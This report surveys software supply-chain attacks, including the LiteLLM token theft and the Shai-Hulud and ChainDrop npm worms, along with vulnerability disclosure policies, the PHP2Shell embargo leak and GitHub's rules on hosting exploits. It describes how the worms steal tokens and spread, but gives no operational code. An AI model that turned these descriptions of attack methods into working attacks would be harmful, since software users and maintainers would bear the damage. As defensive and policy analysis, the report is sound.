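Popularity probably explains much of the difference. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* separates legitimate packages that attackers have hijacked from packages that attackers created. A hijacked package has many users, so someone soon notices, and the attacker has to do as much damage as possible in a few hours. A package that imitates an obscure tool has few users and can go unnoticed for much longer. Most newly found malicious packages are of this second kind.

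### What faster action would have saved: LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. People and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions using a publishing token, a string of characters that lets software upload releases without a password. They had stolen the token through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran and the attackers had already compromised. The malicious versions searched computers for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

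According to PyPI's *Incident Report*, the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and administrators quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes later. The malicious versions had about 119,000 downloads during those 2 hours 32 minutes (the two intervals add up to a minute less because of rounding).

If the downloads were evenly spread, there were roughly 780 a minute. The table shows what two other responses would have changed.

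| Response | Downloads prevented | Downloads that still happen |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI quarantines the project at the first report | about 57,000 | about 62,000 |
| Half of installations wait one day | about 60,000 | about 60,000 |
| All installations wait one day | about 119,000 | almost none |

The download rate was probably not constant. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes, about 1,020 a minute, and places the quarantine at the end of that period, much earlier than the time PyPI gives. If PyPI's total and times are right and both counts start at the same moment, downloads must have slowed after that. Quarantine at the first report would then have prevented closer to 50,000 downloads.

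The one-day delay in the last row of the table looks much better than a perfect response by PyPI only if we assume that somebody would still have found the malware within a day. FutureSearch attributes the discovery to a mistake by the attackers. Their code kept starting copies of itself until it overloaded the computer. If nobody had installed the new version, no computer would have crashed, and the discovery would have depended on outside scanners.

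Quarantining a package at the first report would also let anyone with an account cut off a library with millions of users by sending a single false report. PyPI therefore gives trusted reporters more weight and quarantines a package automatically only when there are enough reports. One early proposal was to require two trusted reporters, or one trusted reporter and one ordinary user. Automatic quarantine stopped a malicious release of telnyx, another package in the same campaign, 1 hour 57 minutes after the first report. That was slower than the administrators had been with LiteLLM, presumably because the system needed more reports before acting.

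Users could have protected themselves with a lock file, which records the exact version and a fingerprint of every package a program needs. An installer that follows the file ignores newer versions. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that use LiteLLM had declared requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Even after the quarantine, the attackers could still use the credentials they had stolen until each owner replaced them.

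### The npm worms

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM used stolen credentials to reach other projects. Shai-Hulud does this automatically because it is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for npm publishing tokens. It then adds itself to the other packages that each token can publish and releases new versions. Any developer who installs one of these versions can pass the worm on.

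The worm's first wave began on September 16, 2025, according to Aikido's timeline. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads containing recognisable pieces of the worm. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports more than 700 affected packages. A second wave followed on November 24, two weeks before npm was due to cancel its older publishing tokens. CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* reports that Aikido counted 492 packages in this wave, but Kroll cites another firm's count of 800.

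Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded more waves in April and May 2026. By then, new variants had become much easier to publish. Akamai, an internet services company, found the worm's source code on GitHub on May 12, the day after a group named TeamPCP released a new version, and copycats followed. That month, one hijacked account published 639 malicious versions in an hour.

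The ChainDrop worm, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, appeared on August 4, 2026. Attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a popular data storage library. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 430 affected packages. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* also counts more than 400, but puts their combined monthly downloads at 1.3 billion. The headline of TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* seems to confuse packages with versions, since the article quotes Aikido's count of 1,381 versions of 868 packages.

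Researchers who count infected packages at different hours while a worm is spreading will get different totals, so "several hundred packages" is about as precise as one can be. The billions of downloads are less informative because they reflect how popular the packages normally are, and most were of clean versions.

GitHub had announced npm's new scan a week before ChainDrop but gave no start date, so it is unclear whether the worm had to get past it. Later in August, Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* described a worm that copied itself to PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry, as well as npm. Three separate organisations have to find and remove the copies of a worm like that.

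### What a provenance attestation proves

Shai-Hulud depended on long-lived tokens, which developers often left on their own computers or in the automated systems that build their releases. Trusted publishing removes the need for these tokens, so a worm that searches a developer's laptop finds none to steal. The maintainer tells the registry which project and which automated build procedure may publish a package. When that procedure runs, the build service, such as GitHub Actions, confirms the procedure's identity to the registry, which then accepts the upload using a credential that soon expires.

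PyPI reported at the end of 2025 that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads. Trusted publishing can also produce a provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how a file was built, and about 17% of uploads had one.

FutureSearch argued that trusted publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. Trusted publishing would have made a stolen PyPI token useless, but the attackers could still have tried to take over the build procedure. The ChainDrop attackers did something similar. They used their control of the maintainer's GitHub account to add malicious files to the project's main source code and trigger a new release. The usual build procedure then built and published the package with a valid attestation.

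That attestation was accurate, because GitHub's system had built those files from that project's source code. An attestation records where a file came from, not whether its source code is safe, just as the valid signatures on xz showed only that Jia Tan had signed the releases. The package that Endor Labs examined later in August also had valid provenance.

A missing attestation can reveal more than a valid one. The malicious LiteLLM versions had no matching release on the project's GitHub page. GitHub says people now investigate when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, because this may mean someone is uploading with a stolen token. The company firewall that GitHub (2026) introduced in October can check for this change before a package reaches an employee's computer.

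npm has also added a second approval. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it. Approval requires two-factor authentication, so an attacker who controls only the build procedure cannot finish the release. This could have stopped the keyv releases if the attackers had no way to approve them, but projects have to choose to use it.

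Another change limits what a package can do during installation. npm used to run set-up programs inside packages automatically, which let worms start running before the developer had used the package. Version 12, released in July 2026, runs these programs only if the developer approves them (Trent (2026), in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*). In the 2023 study of PyPI, about 69% of the classified malicious packages attacked during installation, which suggests how much this kind of change might help. The rest attacked only when someone loaded or ran the code.

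### When the author is the attacker

All these identity checks assume that the package's owner means well. In March 2016 Azer Koçulu withdrew more than 250 of his packages from npm after the registry gave the name of one of them to a company called Kik. Another was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of programs depended on it, directly or through other packages, and developers around the world could not build their software. npm restored left-pad within hours against Koçulu's wishes, which the open-source licence allowed it to do.

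npm then restricted withdrawal. An author can now remove a new version within 72 hours if no other package depends on it. After that the package must also have few downloads and only one owner. The rule treats a published package as something its users have come to rely on, even though one person still owns it.

An author can still publish a destructive version of their own package. In January 2022 Marak Squires, who had complained that large companies used his work without paying, released a version of his package colors that sent programs into an endless loop. He also emptied his package faker. GitHub suspended his account and npm restored an older version of faker. Two months later, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the author of node-ipc added code that overwrote files on computers that appeared to be in Russia or Belarus.

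*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) classes all three packages as protestware, meaning software that its own maintainers alter as a protest. Trusted publishing and a second approval would not have helped, since the maintainers were publishing from their own accounts. Registries can treat such a release like any other malware and restore or keep the earlier versions. People who had not yet installed the altered versions were safe.

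### Making new versions wait

Installation delays began as a response to npm's rule that authors could withdraw a new version within 72 hours. In 2019 Renovate, a tool that updates the packages a project uses, added an option to wait before adopting a new version. Attacks later gave developers a stronger reason to wait. GitHub's own update tool, Dependabot, added a delay setting in July 2025, and Socket (2026) reported in February that npm's installer had one too.

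Few projects used Dependabot's delay setting at first. Tanaka and colleagues found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular projects in the ten months to April 2026. Most chose a seven-day delay. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from an automatic checking tool. One project had misconfigured the setting, so it delayed nothing. In July 2026 GitHub made a three-day delay the default, which will probably matter more than all those individual decisions. GitHub exempts security fixes because delaying them would leave users exposed to flaws that attackers already know about.

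Delaying the installation of new versions works best against hijacked popular packages, which people usually catch within hours. OpenSourceMalware points out that a delay can be useless against a malicious package with a misleading name, which may stay online for months before anybody looks. The delay also relies on someone examining the new version during the wait. Scanners can do this without becoming victims, so malware could still be caught if every user waited, but more of the work would fall on the small group that already sends PyPI most of its reports.

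PyPI closed a related gap in July 2026, when it began rejecting new files for releases that are at least 14 days old. A release can consist of several files for different kinds of computer, and maintainers could previously add files years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen token could therefore have added a malicious file to an old version that users had chosen because it seemed safe. A delay based only on the release's age would not have helped. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says that nobody is known to have used this trick, and that attackers had probably not realised it was possible.

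The change had stalled for two years because some maintainers add files to old releases when a new version of Python comes out. PyPI's staff checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had done this for Python 3.14 after the 14-day limit. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, the developers' discussion, gives a wider count of 1,295 projects in about a year. Those maintainers now have to publish a new release of their package instead.

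### What removal leaves behind

Copies of a malicious package can remain on mirrors after the original is removed. The 2023 study found 2,035 malicious packages on 14 mirrors, including 1,661 on Tsinghua University's mirror. It also had download records for 861 malicious packages. For 72% of these, more time passed between discovery and the last download than between publication and discovery. One package was downloaded 1,605 times after its discovery.

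Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or other mirrors, so they may not all represent victims. The researchers who checked the 14 mirrors also found 37 malicious packages with versions that none of the mirrors held but that someone had downloaded in the previous six months, so those mirrors were not the only source.

PyPI has since announced that its index now labels quarantined projects in a machine-readable form. Mirrors can use the label to stop offering those projects, but nothing forces them to. The label covers only quarantine, so once PyPI deletes a project, a mirror has to notice that the entry has disappeared, which some copying software fails to do.

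Attackers can also exploit the names of deleted packages. Language models that write code sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and attackers can register those names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that models also recommend packages that registries have removed as malware. Thirteen of the suggested npm names led to harmless placeholders, which npm leaves behind so that nobody else can take the name. Ten PyPI names had malware records, but the packages were gone. Another fifteen npm names belonged to packages that had disappeared from the registry, two of them with malware records. If an attacker registered one of those names, a developer or coding agent that followed the model's recommendation would install the attacker's package.

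## Who is told about a security flaw, and when is the exploit published?

When a registry confirms that a package is malicious, it has good reason to tell everyone at once, because the attacker already knows and the victims need to change their passwords. Accidental flaws are harder to announce, because a warning that helps users protect themselves also helps attackers find the flaw. Someone therefore has to decide who is told first and how long everyone else waits.

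### Three positions

Supporters of full disclosure want the finder to publish everything immediately. Attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy only keeps the victims ignorant. Users who hear about it can switch off the affected feature or take a server offline before any fix exists. Another argument applies to open source, where the fix itself usually appears in public code. In a dispute over Linux embargoes, a contributor to the public oss-security mailing list who signed as Jason pointed out that attackers read those code changes, so an embargo that continues after the fix is public delays only the official announcement. This argument is strong once a fix exists but much weaker before then.

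Others would keep a flaw secret until the fix is ready, however long that takes. Most users can't repair PHP or Linux themselves, so publishing the details helps attackers much more than it helps them. Some flaws are also very hard to fix, and a deadline wouldn't have given PHP's developers a fix without drawbacks. But maintainers who face no deadline may keep putting the work off, and PHP still had no fix in August 2026.

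Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder first tells the people who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a fix or a deadline. Maintainers get time to work, but they can't decide alone how long users go without being told. The deadline only works if the finder will publish when it passes, even if there is no fix and some users get hurt. Most large projects and security companies follow some version of this, though they disagree about how long the deadline should be, and some set no deadline.

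### From private report to public exploit

A typical case starts with an email to a project's private security address. The maintainers try to reproduce the problem. If it is real, they reserve a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. The catalogue entry has no details until the announcement. While the maintainers write the fix, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo. Distributors may get the patch shortly before its public release so that they can prepare their own updates. The project then publishes the fix with an advisory that lists the affected versions and explains how to update. The exploit, if anyone publishes it, comes after the fix and advisory.

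The Apache Software Foundation's *Reporting security issues in ASF code* sets out much the same steps for the foundation's projects, which include a widely used web server. A project's security team works privately with the person who reported the flaw. Apache issues an advisory for every flaw in released code, even a minor one, and the advisory credits whoever reported it.

Apache's developers normally work in public, which makes it difficult to fix a flaw secretly. The Apache Software Foundation tells them to put the fix through the usual public review but not to mention security in the description. People who only skim the descriptions may miss the flaw, but anyone who studies the code can still find it. Apache sets no fixed deadline. If a project neglects a report, the foundation's central security team reminds it and then escalates, at a pace that depends on the danger to users.

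The linux-distros mailing list has much stricter time limits. It privately gives security staff from Linux distributions early warning of flaws. In August 2026 its members included Debian, Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Operating system distribution security contact lists* from Openwall, the project that runs the list. An embargo on the list can last at most 14 days, and Openwall prefers less than seven. Anyone reporting a kernel flaw must tell the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix before writing to the list. When the embargo ends, the details must go to oss-security immediately.

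The list also required anyone who shared an exploit with its members to publish it within seven days of the flaw's announcement. This stopped a small group of companies from keeping a working exploit that nobody else could study. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) announced a relaxation of the rule, so the seven-day limit no longer applies to everyone.

Some people find the 14-day limit too short. Solar Designer quoted a complaint from Johannes Segitz, a former list member from SUSE, which has its own Linux distribution. Segitz said the limit led people to share information with distributors privately and tell the list only near the end. He accepted that secrets are hard to keep for long, which is the reason for the limit. But if people avoid the list, personal contacts matter more than the number of days in its rules.

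Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other people's software, gives the maker much longer, 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a fix reaches users before then, the team waits another 30 days before publishing its report, to give people time to update. If there is no fix, it publishes the report on day 90.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early notices (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team now publishes the name of the company or project, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but not the technical details. Companies that build on the product can use the notice to prepare for a fix, though an attacker also learns which product to search. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several flaws reported to Apple on October 30, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

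| Body | Longest secrecy | What it tells the public |
|---|---|---|
| linux-distros | 14 days | Full details when the embargo ends |
| Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline | Product and deadline within about a week, full report later |
| Apache | No fixed limit | An advisory once the fix is out |

### Why people keep the secret

The law plays little part in most disclosure decisions, although some governments now require companies to report certain flaws. A researcher who finds a bug in a volunteer project usually has no contract with the project and could publish the details immediately.

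Reputation is one reason researchers and security companies wait to publish an exploit. Researchers want credit for their discoveries, and Apache's advisory credits them publicly. Security companies also need maintainers to take their next report seriously, and maintainers are less likely to do so if the company embarrassed the last project it dealt with.

Distributors have a more practical reason. They want early warning of the next flaw, and linux-distros gives it only to members who accept its rules, so a distributor that leaks a secret could miss many later warnings. Applicants should also take part in the public security community, which makes the arrangement partly an exchange of favours.

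The threat of publication gives maintainers a reason to fix a flaw. Without it, a project could keep asking for another month. Project Zero states its deadline in its first report, so the software's makers know from the start that ignoring the report won't prevent publication.

None of these pressures works on someone who has never agreed to keep quiet and doesn't expect to be part of the next embargo. They also depend on flaws arriving slowly enough for people to deal with them one at a time.

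### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

The first problem was false reports. curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, paid rewards for reports of real flaws in it. Its maintainers ended the scheme in January 2026 because they were spending too much time on AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. A language model can produce a plausible report in seconds, and the reward made it worthwhile to submit almost anything. Ending the payments removed that incentive, but it also gave good researchers less reason to examine curl.

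PHP has had similar trouble. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) counts 15 CVEs published between July 1 and October 21, and more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The security team, a small group of volunteers and contractors, uses AI to help group and check reports. But Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that nobody gets a verdict until a team member has read the report and tried to reproduce the problem.

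Many other reports describe real faults that are not security flaws. *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* (Barron, 2026) describes using grant money to hire a developer for a short time just to work through them. Fixing these faults improves PHP and keeps other people with AI tools from reporting them again.

Real flaws have become a bigger problem than false ones. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws that year by the middle of the month, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, the same share as before, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

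Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI models found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 entries marked as fixed, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of these flaws had a recorded fix. Some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and others may have received their report only recently. Even so, the models clearly found flaws faster than maintainers fixed them.

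Deadlines work badly with a backlog like this. If a laboratory reported several thousand flaws and published each one after 90 days, attackers would get a long list of unfixed flaws, many in programs that one or two volunteers maintain. If the laboratory waited instead, maintainers would have less reason to hurry, and users would not know which of their programs were unsafe. Neither choice gives anyone more time to write fixes, so a laboratory could help more by sending a tested patch with each report, although a maintainer would still have to review it.

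Google has kept its 90-day deadline for maintainers, whether a person or an AI found the flaw. Willis explains that Big Sleep, Google DeepMind and Project Zero's AI system for finding flaws, joined the early-notice trial along with the human researchers. A single deadline is easy to understand, and probably fair when Big Sleep finds a few flaws in a large company's product, but it would be harder on a volunteer who got twenty reports in a week.

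### PHP2Shell: ten weeks of secrecy

The two PHP flaws of October 2026 tested almost every part of this process. Both were in how PHP cleans up after something goes wrong.

PHP limits how much memory each web request can use. If a request reached the limit while PHP was partway through preparing data, PHP could leave that data incomplete and later treat it as valid. On a common type of web server with its default settings, an outsider could use this to run commands without logging in, before any of the website's own code had started. The second flaw appeared after a fatal error, when PHP could keep pointing to memory it had already released from an earlier request. A later request might then use that memory.

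A PHP developer had noticed the memory limit problem in 2024, when nobody knew a way to exploit it. In 2026 outside researchers began checking PHP with AI. The security firm Calif started its audit on July 30 as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. According to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026), the programme gives open-source projects access to security models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. Calif reported a working attack on August 11. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, another security company, reported it on August 24.

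The PHP Foundation then made the fix its security staff's top priority. The plan was to publish it on Thursday, October 22, 72 days after Calif's report. That was within the 90 days Project Zero would have allowed, but about five times the limit on linux-distros. Krazit writes that the companies wanted the fix to be available as soon as they disclosed the flaws, because AI models could produce exploits so quickly.

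The PHP Foundation thought the plan was working well until two days before the end. At about 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, October 20, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a since-removed post on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The poster cited "a reliable source" for two PHP flaws of the highest severity and gave the planned date of the announcement. Later that day, the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed that the flaws were real.

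Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the forum user said afterwards they hadn't known about any restrictions. If so, no threat to their reputation could have stopped them. The embargo had already failed when someone told them, and after ten weeks a lot of people knew.

Calif then inadvertently made things worse by publishing a video of its exploit working against several targets. Copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. The foundation believes the video helped other people develop exploits faster (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

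PHP brought the release forward by a day but could not publish at once because the fix was still being packaged. When Chainguard released its fixed copies of PHP early, attackers could compare them with the old version while everybody else waited. The foundation publicly accused Chainguard of disregarding weeks of other people's work, and the company did not answer Greig's questions about it. Public criticism and leaving Chainguard out next time were about the only penalties available.

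### Websites go dark

The official fix came out at about 14:00 UTC on Wednesday, roughly 23 hours after the leak. Security agencies in Britain, the European Union and the United States advised anyone who couldn't update immediately to consider going offline, and hundreds of websites did, many of them before the fix was out.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, switched off several systems as a precaution, and some readers could not reach parts of Wikipedia that day. *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取* (Alion, 2026) also lists sites belonging to the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre. The BBC temporarily limited access to its site too.

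InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes people who stayed online spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. The embargo had given PHP's developers and the big distributors ten weeks to prepare, but most people who had to install the update had about a day's warning, and only because of the leak.

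Amazon had already recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, three days before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that large-scale attempts began soon after the fix came out. The security company OffSeq runs honeypots, decoy servers that record what attackers send. Its report *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) dates the first suspicious request to 21:57 UTC on Tuesday, seven hours after the leak and about sixteen hours before the fix. Attacks could not succeed against these decoys, so their records show what people tried but not whether it would have worked.

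Very few of the attacks worked, at least at first. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports more than 50,000 attempts by October 26, from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, but no publicly known victim. Palo Alto Networks had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws and then withdrew the claim. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, provided the best evidence of success when he recorded 35 break-ins on his own honeypots, but he had set up the server to make the attack easy.

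The public exploits apparently did not work. Sanabria, a security commentator, called this lucky and noted that Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, had working exploits but had not released them. The head of Trail of Bits said his company's version worked on ordinary servers under normal load. Withholding it forced attackers to do the difficult part themselves, but also prevented other defenders from testing their systems against a real attack. Sanabria also cited research by the firm Root Evidence suggesting that published exploits are a poor guide to which ones criminals have, so the lack of a working public one was only mildly reassuring.

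Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the emergency was real or the alarm was an overreaction. Organisations that went offline on October 21 could not have known that the public exploits would fail. Going offline for a few hours was reasonable for a site that held private data and couldn't update at once, but it is harder to justify for one that could have installed the update within minutes.

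A third PHP flaw became public two days after the October fix. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that the foundation thought exploiting it required "a very unlikely combination" of settings and left it for a routine release. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, puts that release in November, so the flaw was public for almost four weeks without an official fix. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the November update fixed seven critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete.

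PHP's security team has since begun moving from consensus to majority votes. The foundation also says its leaders would now hear much sooner about a serious flaw whose fix had stalled.

### Do embargoes still buy time?

Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thinks delaying publication of the flaw's details worked. The wave of mass hacking he had expected didn't come. Large hosting companies got the fix early, and most attackers learned the details too late to do much with them. PHP's developers also needed the time. They had ten weeks and still missed something, so a two-week limit would probably have produced a worse fix.

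A patch does not always give attackers a reliable exploit within hours. After October 21, anyone could compare the old code with the new, and many people had AI models to help them. Five days later, watchTowr's head of threat intelligence said that the whole industry had been spending its AI budgets on the flaws, but that reliable attacks on servers in general still weren't happening.

But Whittaker also thinks luck played a large part, because these flaws were unusually hard to exploit. With an easier flaw, attackers might be ready before most people had read the advisory. Apache's practice of hiding the purpose of a fix is especially vulnerable, because a model can search thousands of dull code changes for a disguised repair without the patience a person would need.

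The embargo may not have kept the flaw secret. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the same underlying problem within two weeks. They were looking at the same project at the same time, so this overstates how often strangers would find the same flaw by chance. Still, an attacker with similar tools could have found it too. Whittaker says the attempts before the release suggest that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or discovered the flaws themselves. The embargo's only effect on those attacks was to keep the targets uninformed.

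An embargo also can't help people who never update. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions that the project no longer supports. Cisco Talos, a security research group, estimated that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might never receive the fix.

An embargo therefore still seems to give developers time to write a fix, but operators less time to install it. That is a reason to end the secrecy soon after the fix is ready, and to give ordinary operators some warning so that they can at least find out whether they run the software. An early notice like Project Zero's might provide that warning. But the leaked forum post was also a kind of early notice, with the product, the severity and the date, and OffSeq recorded its first suspicious request seven hours later.

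## When may tools built for attack be shared openly?

Calif and Trail of Bits chose to keep their PHP exploits private. GitHub's rules would have let them publish the code as soon as the fix was out, even though attackers were already trying to use the flaws. GitHub adopted those rules in 2021, after it removed an exploit for a Microsoft product and security researchers protested.

### The Exchange exploit

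On March 2, 2021, Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was using four flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email software, to break into servers that ran it. The flaws became known as ProxyLogon, and other groups soon began exploiting them too. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reports that hackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide.

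About a week after Microsoft released patches, an independent researcher, Nguyen Jang, studied them to work out how the attack worked. He posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined two of the flaws. GitHub disabled the code about six hours later, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021), and said it did so because attackers were actively exploiting the flaw.

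Microsoft owns GitHub, so the removal looked self-interested. The Record attributed the removal to Microsoft's security team, and some researchers complained that GitHub left up exploits for other companies' patched software. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Kryptos Logic, disagreed, saying in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* that he had seen GitHub remove malicious code aimed at other companies' products too.

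Jang himself told Vice that it was fine to take the code down. He said the code didn't work without some changes, and that he had wanted to warn people to patch before things got worse. Three researchers got the code to work after adjusting it.

Others argued about whether he should have published it at all. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, said that a public exploit can prompt organisations to install a patch. Other analysts replied that some small organisations don't have the staff to patch quickly, even under pressure. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought researchers should study such exploits privately and publish advice on defence instead.

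The removal probably achieved little. One researcher pointed out the next day that the code was still available on another site, and GitHub later let Jang and others upload it again.

### The public consultation

GitHub's rule at the time banned anything that "contains or installs any active malware or exploits". Read literally, the rule covered much of the security research on the site, but GitHub had never enforced it that way. In April 2021 the company proposed new wording and asked for public comments. GitHub's chief security officer, Hanley (2021), distinguished actively harmful content from "at-rest code" that supports research in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*.

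GitHub's draft policy banned malware and exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates* reports that most commenters disliked it. Jason Lang of the security company TrustedSec said it would make GitHub decide what counts as harm. One person might apply that label to a single proof of concept, and another to all of Metasploit, a well-known collection of exploits. Robert Graham of Errata Security objected that attackers' programs already downloaded his code automatically, so he would be breaking the new rule without doing anything.

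Commenters made similar points in the discussion that vollmera (2021) opened on GitHub's behalf. One noted that attackers use Mimikatz, the password-extraction tool, every day, so it would always be part of an active attack. Several objected to a request that authors give a security contact, because a company could use the address to threaten a researcher who wanted to stay anonymous. Another asked whether removing an exploit had ever slowed its spread. Someone answered that this depends on how easily attackers can fit the code into their existing tools. Someone else thought that removal mostly pushes exploits into private circles, where defenders can't study them.

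GitHub revised the draft twice in May. Hanley wrote in the discussion that the company did not want to judge the intent behind dual-use projects and had meant to narrow the old rule. The final version followed in June.

### What GitHub's policy allows

GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* bans directly supporting unlawful attacks only if they cause "technical harms", which it defines as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. The list doesn't mention data theft, the goal of many intruders, although "data loss" might cover it. Other rules deal with harm to people, including harm from image-abuse tools.

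The ban applies only to content that had no dual-use purpose before the abuse began. It therefore covers an account created to send malware to victims, but not Mimikatz, no matter how many criminals use it.

*Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* explains that GitHub made its permission for dual-use content explicit because people could have read the older wording as hostile to such projects. GitHub presumes good intentions, so its staff don't have to guess at motives, but a criminal who describes an attack tool as research also gets the benefit of the doubt.

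GitHub restricts a dual-use project only if abuse is very widespread and an ongoing attack is using GitHub itself to distribute the exploit or malware. Criminals who download a tool once and run it from their own computers don't meet this test. GitHub said the Exchange attackers were exploiting the flaw, but it didn't say they were fetching Jang's code from its servers, so his code would probably have stayed up under the present policy.

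If a project does meet the test, GitHub usually puts it behind a login wall. This hardly hinders a person, who can open an account in a few minutes, but it can stop malware that automatically downloads a file from a public address. GitHub removes such a project only when a login wall isn't possible, as with a gist, a page for sharing a short piece of code. Jang had posted his exploit as a gist, so if it had met the test, GitHub would still have had to take it down.

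GitHub's restrictions are temporary "where feasible" and apply to one copy of a tool. GitHub says it does not use them to permanently remove a tool from the site. It tries to tell the owner, but any appeal goes to GitHub itself, and its *Acceptable Use Policies* give it "full discretion" over enforcement. One commenter had asked whether GitHub would publish its evidence when it removed something, but the policy does not commit it to doing so.

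The npm registry is an exception because people go there to install code, not to study it. Installing one package can also install others it depends on, so an exploit published there could harm developers who had never heard of it. The exception is less strict now that package authors can declare legitimate tools that resemble malware.

### How Metasploit chooses its exploits

GitHub decides only whether to store a tool, but the people who build it also decide what it can do. Metasploit's maintainers have written down how they make that choice. Metasploit is a free framework that penetration testers use to run exploits against systems they have permission to test. Volunteers contribute many of its modules, each of which does one job, such as exploiting a particular flaw.

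Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines* are recommendations with room for exceptions. An exploit should normally give the tester a command line on the target. It should work with little configuration and shouldn't depend on lucky timing. Authors should list only the systems they have tested and, where it is easy, include a check for whether a target is vulnerable. If the software is expensive or the flaw is in a particular device, they should send a recording of the network traffic to prove the exploit works.

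These are mostly rules about quality. They suit testers, who must not crash a client's server, but also intruders, who prefer an exploit that works the first time.

For example, the maintainers want denial-of-service modules, which make a system unavailable, to be "asymmetric" (a little effort has a large effect) and to have some interesting feature. They reject simple flooding attacks that anyone could carry out. A rule meant to limit damage would probably exclude the efficient attacks instead.

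Attacks on web applications should be limited to popular software that many organisations run. The maintainers would welcome an attack on a widely used content management system, but not one that exposed private Facebook profiles, because that would work only on Facebook. This limit separates testing from crime to some extent, since a tester can have hundreds of clients who run the same content management system.

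Metasploit modules may exploit flaws that nobody has patched or disclosed. Rapid7, the company behind Metasploit, offers to handle disclosure and gives the maker of the flawed software 90 days before it releases the exploit. Rapid7's own staff must follow this process, but outside contributors can choose whether to use it and get full credit either way.

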